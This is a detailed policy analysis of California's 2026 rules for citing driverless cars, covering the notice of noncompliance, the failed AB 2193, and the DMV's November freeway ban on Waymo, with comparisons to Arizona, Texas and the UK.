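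San Bruno police, who had stopped the Waymo the year before and found no driver to ticket, welcomed the rule. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol called it "a great standard" and wished the state had adopted it when testing began (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Waymo said it was reviewing the final rules and appreciated the chance to help inform them.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He saw some merit in the argument that "just keeping score" is enough to make a company behave, and thought that whether a violation is fined or only recorded matters less than what happens afterward.

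### The bill that would have brought back the ticket

While the DMV was finishing its rules, Assemblymember Tri Ta was trying to let police write ordinary traffic tickets for driverless cars. His bill, AB 2193, at first sent the ticket for an empty car to its registered owner. A person in the driver's seat would usually get the ticket, even if the software was driving. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Transportation objected in *AB 2193 (Ta)* (2026) that the bill would make owners pay for the mistakes of the company that built the technology.

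Ta amended the bill on April 8. The ticket for a level 4 or 5 car driving itself would now go to the manufacturer. The driver of a level 3 car would still get the ticket, but could argue in court that the system was responsible. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 2193* (2026), if the court agreed, the citation would go to the manufacturer. This would have closed a gap in the DMV's rules, under which a level 3 driver can get a ticket dismissed and nobody is held responsible for the violation.

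The bill's supporters included the state labor federation, the Teamsters, several other unions and the sheriffs' association. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *AB 2193 (Ta)* (2026) also lists Streets Are For Everyone, a road safety group, as a supporter. Two committees passed the bill, by 16 to 0 and 9 to 0, and neither had any opposition on file.

The labor federation mainly argued that it was unfair for California to shield companies from consequences that human drivers face every day. This argument does not depend on whether a fine would change a company's behavior. A person who has just paid a $300 ticket may reasonably resent that Alphabet pays nothing, even though the amount would be trivial to the company.

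The federation was less enthusiastic about Ta's bill as a deterrent. It warned that without escalating consequences, citations could become "just another cost of doing business". Ting had used nearly the same words in 2024 to explain why AB 1777 should not rely on fines. The federation shared Ting's concern about small fines, but it wanted repeated violations to lead eventually to suspension or revocation of the company's permit, much as points can lead to the loss of a human driver's license.

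The bill failed two weeks after the DMV adopted its rules. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2193 (Ta)* (2026), dated May 13, estimated that writing the regulations the bill required would cost the DMV more than $150,000, from an account heading for insolvency. It also relayed the highway patrol's warning that officers might not know whether to write a citation or a notice. The committee's staff still described the DMV's final rules as imminent, although the state had approved them on April 28. On May 14 the committee held the bill, which kept it from a vote of the full Assembly.

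The highway patrol had a point, because AB 2193 left the notice of noncompliance in the Vehicle Code, and an officer who saw an empty robotaxi run a red light would have had two forms for the same violation. The legislature could have fixed that by telling officers when to use each. The Judicial Council's 2024 objection, that traffic courts have no workable way to collect from a manufacturer that ignores a ticket, would have been harder to meet. Ta's bill let companies contest their citations but did not address how a court would make them pay.

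### What the DMV told the Assembly

On June 8, three weeks before police could start issuing notices, the Assembly's transportation committee held a hearing on the new rules. The committee's chair, Lori Wilson, asked the DMV whether it had an objective standard for acting on a notice. Miguel Acosta, who heads the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, did not give one. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), he said the DMV would investigate every incident, check for an imminent hazard, and look at how the manufacturer planned to fix the problem.

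That is a stronger promise than the rules contain. Acosta's answer also gives outsiders no way to tell whether the DMV is doing its job. The department has good reasons not to fix a penalty in advance, since one wrong-way trip on a freeway may matter more than 50 illegal U-turns. But it could have published a threshold for opening a formal investigation, such as three notices for the same fault in a month, without committing itself to any penalty.

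Acosta also told the committee that the DMV had revoked three permits and issued 14 suspensions since 2014. But the California State Assembly staff's background paper for the same hearing said the DMV had taken only two actions against manufacturers. The DMV's count is more likely to be right because it issues the orders. The staff may have counted only the best-known cases, Cruise and Pony.ai, the only two Acosta named. Seventeen actions in 12 years make the DMV look less timid than the staff suggested, though the total doesn't show how many concerned bad driving.

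Wilson then asked why the DMV relied on the company to report its own violations. Acosta answered that the DMV had "required in regulation" that both the police agency and the manufacturer send it the notice. The staff's paper says police do not have to send it. The written rule requires police to send a copy only when they did not stop the car, so neither statement is quite right.

Nothing in the rule prevents police agencies from following Acosta's description anyway, and doing so would solve the problem. If they don't, the DMV has to rely on the company after a stop. A company would be foolish to hide a notice, because it would be risking its permit to conceal a violation that carries no fine. But an honest company with thousands of cars could still lose a notice, and the DMV would have no copy to compare with the company's records.

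The highway patrol's witnesses were more positive about the notice than the patrol had been about Ta's bill. Lieutenant Dave Fawson said it would give the DMV the "eyes of law enforcement officers" across the state, whereas earlier reports had usually come from the public and might not have described a real problem. Assistant Chief Tye Meeks said the patrol had explained the form to officials in cities including San Francisco, Los Angeles and Riverside, and that a training video was available online.

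Meeks also said that if a truck skips a weigh station, officers will stop it and write a notice to appear if a human was driving, or a notice of noncompliance if not. Meeks said the standard "does not change". That may be true of the driving standard, but only the human driver has to pay a fine.

Several witnesses were more worried about secrecy than about fines. Elise Sanguinetti, a past president of the Consumer Attorneys of California, said the rules did not guarantee public access to the information that companies must now report. Scott Moura, a Berkeley engineering professor, wanted the data open so that independent researchers could study it. Matt Broad of the Teamsters complained that the public could not see the data and that the rules had "no independent fine schedule" to enforce compliance. Broad contrasted the rules with AB 3061, the 2024 reporting bill that Newsom vetoed, which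 would have made companies' citations public.

Wilson replied that the DMV had made its earlier, more limited data public, and promised to ask whether it would do the same with the new reports. Publication matters a good deal when a notice carries no fine, because a company that wants passengers and permission to enter new cities has reason to care about a public list of its violations, even if the list costs it nothing directly. Koopman's suggestion that keeping score might be enough is much more convincing if the records are public.

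The industry mostly asked legislators to wait. Renée Gibson of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association said the rules gave the DMV "substantial enforcement authority", and Zoox and several business groups urged legislators to let the rules take effect before adding more. The request was fair in June, when no officer had yet written a notice, but it does not address the complaint about fines, because a year of notices will not show what effect fines would have had.

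Waymo's witnesses did not discuss fines. Allison Drutchas, a lawyer for the company, said that in 170 million driverless miles through December 2025, its cars had 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Even if that comparison is sound, it doesn't settle whether companies should pay for violations, because a car that avoids crashes can still block crosswalks.

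Some problems that robotaxis cause involve no traffic violation, so neither a fine nor a notice would address them. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told the committee about "sleeper calls", when Waymo cannot wake a passenger and calls 911. Firefighters went to 284 such calls in 2025, and in 277 of them the passenger woke up and left without going to a hospital. The calls took crews out of service for a total of 113 hours, an average of about 24 minutes per call. Waymo said it first phones the rider, calls into the car and turns up the music, and that it was working with the fire department on better ways to wake people.

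### A small fine or a large threat

The DMV's case for the notice starts from the fact that the manufacturer can fix the problem. A ticket may teach one human driver to stop properly at red lights, but a software update can correct every car in a fleet. That is a good reason to tell the manufacturer quickly, but it doesn't justify leaving out a fine, because the state could send one with the notice.

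The better argument against fines is that the DMV can already do much more than fine a company. If a ride brings in $20, a statewide suspension at September's ridership would cost Waymo about $1 million a day in lost fares. Restrictions can also hurt. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported the DMV's freeway ban in November, after which Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 US operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A traffic fine seems very unlikely to have that effect.

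But deterrence also depends on how likely a penalty is. A suspension also strands riders, so the DMV probably won't impose one over a handful of illegal turns. A company can therefore be fairly confident that minor violations will cost it nothing. A fine would make the company pay for each violation without the DMV having to decide that the whole fleet is dangerous.

A ticket, unlike a notice, would also lead to a finding on whether the car broke the law, because someone would have to either pay it or contest it in court. Proven violations would give a regulator better evidence of how well a company's cars drive than allegations would. This seems a stronger reason to want real tickets than the money does, although the Judicial Council would have objected to the extra cases.

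### San Francisco's parking tickets

Waymo already pays parking fines in San Francisco, which gives some evidence of what small fines do. The 2025 and 2026 figures below are city data from Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), which took the 2024 count from a Washington Post analysis. The fleet sizes are for the whole Bay Area, and the last column assumes that each fleet size held for the full period.

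| Period | Tickets | Tickets per day | Fleet | Tickets per car, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 1.6 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 11.4 | More than 800 (August) | About 5.2 |
| 2026, to July 19 | 4,131 | 20.7 | More than 1,200 | About 6.3 |

The fines from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 totaled $957,008 for 8,309 tickets. The average was about $115 per ticket, slightly more than the 2024 average of $110.

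Tickets per day rose by about 80% between 2025 and 2026, but the fleet grew by about half, which accounts for most of the increase. Tickets per car rose by about a fifth. Without a fleet figure for 2024, we cannot tell how much of the sevenfold jump from 2024 to 2025 came from fleet growth.

The rise per car is only a rough estimate. Waymo was still adding cars, so its average fleet in the first half of 2026 was probably below 1,200. If it was 1,000, the rate was about 7.5 tickets per car. The rate may have risen because Waymo's cars drove more each day or because parking officers became quicker to ticket them. The figures are too weak to prove that Waymo's parking got worse, but they show no sign of improvement.

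At the 2026 rate, parking fines cost Waymo about $2 per car per day. Each of its cars gives about 20 rides a day statewide, so the fines add roughly ten cents to the cost of a ride. A company could easily pay that indefinitely. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it was cooperating with the city and learning from its cars' mistakes. That may be true, because we don't know how many tickets it would have received without that effort.

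These figures support Ting's view that a company can treat cheap tickets as a cost of doing business, but they are less relevant to moving violations. A robotaxi that stops illegally may save its passenger a walk, so Waymo gets some benefit in exchange for the $115. Running a red light saves only a few seconds and risks a crash that could make the company lose its permit. Waymo therefore already has strong reasons to prevent red-light violations, and a small fine would add little to them.

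The figures also cannot show what effect a large fine would have. The month of the hearing, legislators were considering SB 1246, a bill by state senator Dave Cortese that would have let local authorities penalize companies for cars that block the road. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes penalties of $1,000 for a drivable car that blocks traffic for more than five minutes, $10,000 for one that interferes with an emergency, and $5,000 for failing to keep enough remote staff.

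If each of Waymo's 1,593 recorded stops during the December 2025 blackout had lasted more than five minutes, the $1,000 penalty alone would have come to about $1.6 million in one day, compared with less than $1 million in parking fines over 18 months. Many of the stops were probably shorter. Still, a company might hire more remote staff before the next blackout to avoid such a bill, but it would not do so to avoid a $115 ticket.

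The committee's staff doubted that companies could meet the five-minute limit in city traffic if they had to send a technician. The staff were more sympathetic to penalties for blocking an emergency. Newsom signed SB 1246 on September 30, and the law sets emergency response requirements, according to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a post by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA). The penalties above come from the bill's May 18 version, which legislators could have changed before sending the bill to Newsom.

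### Arizona, Texas and the United Kingdom

Gibson told the June hearing that no other state matched California's permitting, reporting and enforcement, or required companies to report traffic notices. Gibson represents the industry and had reason to make California's rules sound demanding. But other places have settled more clearly who should pay when a driverless car breaks the law.

| | Who answers for the driving | Who pays | Who can withdraw permission |
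|---|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer, through a notice | Nobody, as there is no set fine | The DMV |
| Arizona | The company that files a statement with the state | The same company | The state government |
| Texas | The owner of the automated driving system | The same owner | The Texas DMV |
| United Kingdom | A company the government has authorized or licensed | The same company, if the regulator penalizes it | The transport secretary |

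Before running cars without a human driver in Arizona, a company must file a written statement with the state's transportation department acknowledging that it may receive a traffic citation if a car breaks the law. This requirement comes from a 2021 law that built on a 2018 executive order. An officer in Phoenix therefore does not need to find a driver or use a special form for driverless cars.

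Arizona has no equivalent of California's three permits, but its government can still stop a company. In March 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company's testing in the state. California has more detailed powers, but Arizona's example shows that a state can ticket a company for small violations and still be able to suspend it for serious ones.

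Texas solved the problem with a 2017 law that treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator for purposes of traffic law compliance, even if the owner is nowhere near the car. California's definition of an operator does not extend to traffic tickets. With a provision like Texas's, California might not have needed a notice of noncompliance, though its courts would still have had to collect the fines.

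For years, Texas could issue tickets for driverless cars' traffic violations but had no permit it could revoke. Under a 2025 law, SB 2807, companies need the Texas DMV's authorization to run driverless cars commercially, and the department can restrict, suspend or revoke it. Texas's permit rules are now closer to California's, but Texas still uses tickets, which California gave up.

Police who can ticket driverless cars may not do so often. The headline count in Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) leaves at most 19 tickets for moving violations. Waymo's cars may seldom break traffic law in front of Austin's police, or officers may not think the ticket is worth the trouble.

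The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to what critics of California's rules want, although it does not rely on roadside tickets. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorize it, and a company, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how the car drove itself. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has further duties.

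If either company breaches its obligations, the regulator can order it to put things right or impose a monetary penalty, and the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw permission. The same authority controls both the penalty and the permit, so the traffic courts do not have to collect unpaid tickets from manufacturers. California's legislature could have given its DMV a similar power, and Assembly staff suggested in 2024 that the department ask for one.

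The British system is mostly untried. The Act left much of the detail to later regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027. Until then, nobody can say whether Britain's regulator will use its power to fine robotaxi companies more readily than California's DMV uses its power over permits.

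## The first months of enforcement, July to December 2026

Police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance since July 1, 2026, but the DMV does not appear to have published a count of them. No public data seems to show which police agencies issued notices, which companies received them, what the violations were, or what the DMV did next. No individual notice seems to have made the news.

Police may have used the form without attracting news coverage. The San Bruno U-turn became famous in 2025 because officers had no ticket to write and joked about it on Facebook. An officer filling in a form and leaving it in the car is much less newsworthy. Still, Maxwell explained the notice to San Francisco readers on November 11, more than four months after it became available, and listed the violations it covers but described no actual case.

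The DMV should know how many notices there are. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, each notice has a unique file name with a date, a time and a prefix that shows whether the car operates under a permit for testing with a driver, testing without one, or deployment. An employee could use the file names alone to count the notices by permit type, but not by violation.

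In February 2026, the California DMV listed the notices among the data that would replace its old reports on how often test cars dropped out of self-driving mode. It published the earlier data but has not committed to publishing the notices.

There is also little public guidance for police. At the June hearing, the highway patrol mentioned an online training video and briefings for city officials. The California DMV's July memo to companies describes how an officer delivers a notice but gives no advice on which violations deserve one. San Francisco's police department does not appear to have published a replacement for its 2023 directive.

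Officers had an early chance to use the form on July 4. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that several Waymos had technical trouble near the Golden Gate Bridge during the holiday celebrations, and that at least one drove over an exploding firework with two passengers inside. The passengers smelled smoke and got out unharmed at the next intersection.

It is unclear which violation an officer would have written on a notice that night. Driving over a firework is dangerous but not obviously a traffic violation, though stopping in a traffic lane may be. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), SB 1246 will give local authorities a more direct remedy from 2028 if a stalled car holds up emergency crews, allowing penalties of up to $10,000 for obstructions of more than 30 minutes.

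### What a count could show

Even an accurate count of notices would mean little without the number of driverless miles. Waymo's commercial cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September 2026, nearly double the distance of a year earlier. At that rate of growth, notices would nearly double in a year with no change in how the cars drove or how closely police watched them. The California State Assembly staff's June paper put Waymo's total at 61.5 million miles over a period that began in 2023, and the company drove more than half that distance from July to September.

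The table uses Waymo's real mileage, but the notices and the small company are invented.

| Case | Miles | Notices | Notices per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, July to September | 33.3 million | 100 | 3.0 |
| Waymo, if police wrote up twice as many violations | 33.3 million | 200 | 6.0 |
| A small company with no notices | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The same small company with one notice | 200,000 | 1 | 5.0 |

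A single notice takes the small company from a perfect record to a worse rate than Waymo has with 100 notices. Rates for companies this small will mostly reflect chance until the companies have driven many more miles.

The DMV now collects mileage from commercial services itself, but it is unclear which months the first quarterly reports cover. Its memo makes them due on September 30, the last day of the first full quarter after the rules took effect, when companies could hardly have complete figures for that quarter. If the figures for July to September are due with the next batch, on December 31, the DMV may not yet have the mileage it needs to calculate a rate for the first three months of notices. It could use the mileage that Waymo reports to the CPUC in the meantime.

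The notice rate also depends on where the cars drive. Freeways have no crosswalks or stop signs, so a car has fewer ways to break the law there. Suppose a fifth of Waymo's miles were on freeways and led to no notices. Without those miles, the same 100 notices would come to about 3.8 per million miles, a quarter more than before. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November, so Waymo's notice rate could rise even if its cars drive no worse.

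On August 14, halfway through the first quarter of notices, the CPUC approved the passenger safety plan for Waymo's larger service area and for its Ojai vehicle. If Waymo adds many miles in quiet suburbs, its rate of notices per mile could fall even if its software doesn't improve.

Test cars need separate figures because a safety driver may take over before the car breaks the law. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, and the Assembly's staff counted 4.192 million of those miles as driverless.

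Differences in police attention are probably the biggest source of error in the notice counts. An officer has to be present, recognize the car as an AV, have a form on hand and think it worth filling in even though the company will pay nothing. A city that assigns officers to watch a few busy intersections could issue more notices in a week than a neighboring city does in a year.

In the spring, before police could issue notices, a California driver said that two Waymos had cut her off and blocked her for nearly 50 minutes. DeGeurin reported that the incident led to a frantic 911 call. Under the current rules, such an incident would be counted only if an officer arrived before the cars moved.

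Comparing two companies in the same city over the same months avoids some of this problem because the same officers watch both. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is harder. Officers may spot robotaxis' mistakes more easily because the cars are conspicuous, or they may report fewer mistakes because a notice carries no fine.

### Construction zones on the freeways

The DMV's most serious known action in these months was to ban Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Published accounts of the ban do not mention a police notice.

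Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it opened them to public rides in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Freeway construction zones are particularly difficult because crews may close lanes with cones and signs for a single night, so a car cannot rely on a map that shows the road as open.

On May 18, 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused its freeway rides that month. In June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, as Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, recounted. The recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis, according to the headline of a June 18 TechCrunch story linked in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. That was roughly Waymo's whole national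 fleet. (A recall of self-driving software usually means an update, so nobody has to take the cars to a dealer.)

While the recall was open, the DMV could have suspended Waymo's permit for the recalled cars on both city streets and freeways, but it let the city service continue. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman later told KQED about "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May incidents. It is unclear whether the DMV ordered those restrictions or Waymo adopted them itself.

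Waymo returned to the freeways later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. That three cars did so at the same closure suggests a fault in their shared software rather than an isolated error. Waymo had known about this kind of mistake since at least June and had issued a recall to fix it.

### The patrol cars on I-280

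The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco caught up with California Highway Patrol (CHP) cars running a traffic break. Officers use these breaks to slow all the lanes behind them, usually to protect a crash scene or road crew ahead. Maxwell described a video in which the robotaxi sped past other traffic, came dangerously close to a patrol car, and then appeared to try to pass, at one point with its turn signal on. According to Potter, the footage showed an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

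Maxwell's story dates the encounter to Tuesday, November 10, the day the television station ABC7 shared the video. The DMV dates it to November 6, according to the Associated Press. The DMV's date is more likely to be right, because a video can circulate for days before a station shares it.

The encounter seems a very strong case for a notice, because California Highway Patrol officers were right in front of the car and the risk of a collision would have justified priority review. But the CHP had not commented by November 11, and it is not publicly known whether an officer wrote a notice.

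If an officer wrote a notice without stopping the car, the 72-hour deadline for sending it was Monday, November 9. A copy mailed that day could have reached the DMV on Tuesday at the earliest. The DMV issued its order on Wednesday, which was Veterans Day, when the post office makes no regular deliveries. After a traffic stop, a notice marked for priority could have arrived sooner, because Waymo would have had to submit it electronically within 24 hours of receiving it.

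The DMV did not need to wait for the mail, because the highway patrol could have called the department and anyone could watch the video by Tuesday.

### The order of November 11

The order took effect on November 11, but the DMV did not announce it until November 17, so some accounts give the later date. It bars Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", according to a statement from Groveman quoted by the Associated Press. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets, and it continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

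Groveman said the driverless freeway service posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. Groveman also told KQED that the I-280 encounter had contributed to the order, but the encounter seems to have been a secondary reason, since the DMV's explanation of the hazard refers only to construction zones.

The DMV very probably issued the order under section 228.22, which allows it to restrict a deployment permit, together with the imminent-hazard ground in section 228.24, although news reports of the order do not name the regulation. Potter reported that the DMV had added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, a change that section 228.22 allows. The order also covers driverless tests, so the DMV presumably relied on its testing rules as well. Inside Global Tech cites section 227.48 for the corresponding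 power over testing permits.

The hazard finding seems well-founded even though nobody was hurt on Route 101, because it requires only a substantial likelihood of severe injury. A worker on foot has little protection from a car at freeway speed, and Waymo's earlier fix had not prevented another incursion. Waymo's best answer would be that its cars can fail to recognize a closure and still avoid the people inside it. If none of the earlier incursions caused an injury either, that would be some evidence for this argument, but luck could also explain a dozen or so incursions without an injury.

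It is not known whether police notices played any part. The DMV cited incidents in its public explanation but did not say how it learned of them. For the earlier incursions, the DMV had a better source than the police, because Waymo had to send it a copy of any federal safety defect report. Officers could have issued notices only for incursions they saw, and a crew working behind cones at night may have no police with it.

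Waymo had five days after receiving the order to request a hearing. If it received the order on November 11, the deadline was November 16, the day before the public learned of the ban. A request made on the last day would have given the DMV until December 7 to hold the hearing. Waymo's public statements do not suggest that it is fighting the order.

### Waymo's response and the position in December

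Waymo went further than California required and stopped its freeway service nationwide. According to Aguilar Prieto, it had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A company spokesperson said the restriction was temporary and would allow Waymo to "evaluate our performance", and that the company was working "diligently and responsibly" with the DMV to resume service.

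The DMV has no authority in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, and Waymo did not explain in detail why it stopped there. The simplest explanation is that its cars use mostly the same software everywhere, so a car that misreads a closure in Burlingame might misread one in Phoenix. Waymo may also have wanted to avoid a similar order from another state.

Waymo's defense of its record was weaker. The company pointed out that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and, according to Potter, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to reconcile with its own recall report, which described more than a dozen.

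Potter also noted that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, over the miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. Those figures are averages across all kinds of road. A fleet could have an excellent average and still handle freeway construction zones badly, because it spends so little time in them.

The ban has no end date. Groveman said it would last until Waymo showed it had taken "effective corrective actions" on the deficiencies that led to the ban. Paoletto described a broader requirement, that Waymo prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. If the DMV requires all of this, an update that only enables the cars to recognize cones and closure signs will not be enough.

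On November 18, a week after the order took effect, the ban was still in force and the DMV had given no timeline for reviewing Waymo's fixes. It is unclear whether anything had changed by early December. The DMV has good reason to ask for more evidence this time, because it let Waymo return after the May incidents and similar ones happened in November.

### The Teamsters' lawsuit

In August, the Teamsters sued over the rules that opened California to heavy driverless trucks. The union also dislikes the notice of noncompliance, but it is unclear whether the lawsuit challenges the notice too.

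A ruling against the truck rules alone would not necessarily affect the notice. The notice comes from a statute, and the DMV put it in different sections from the rules on truck weights and routes. A court could restore the ban on heavy driverless trucks while still allowing police to issue notices for robotaxis.

The notice would be at greater risk if a court threw out the whole package, for example because of a mistake in the rulemaking procedure. Section 38752 would remain in the Vehicle Code, but it depends on DMV rules, so officers might have to stop issuing notices until the department adopted new regulations. The Teamsters would gain little from that, because police would again have no citation for an empty car that runs a red light.
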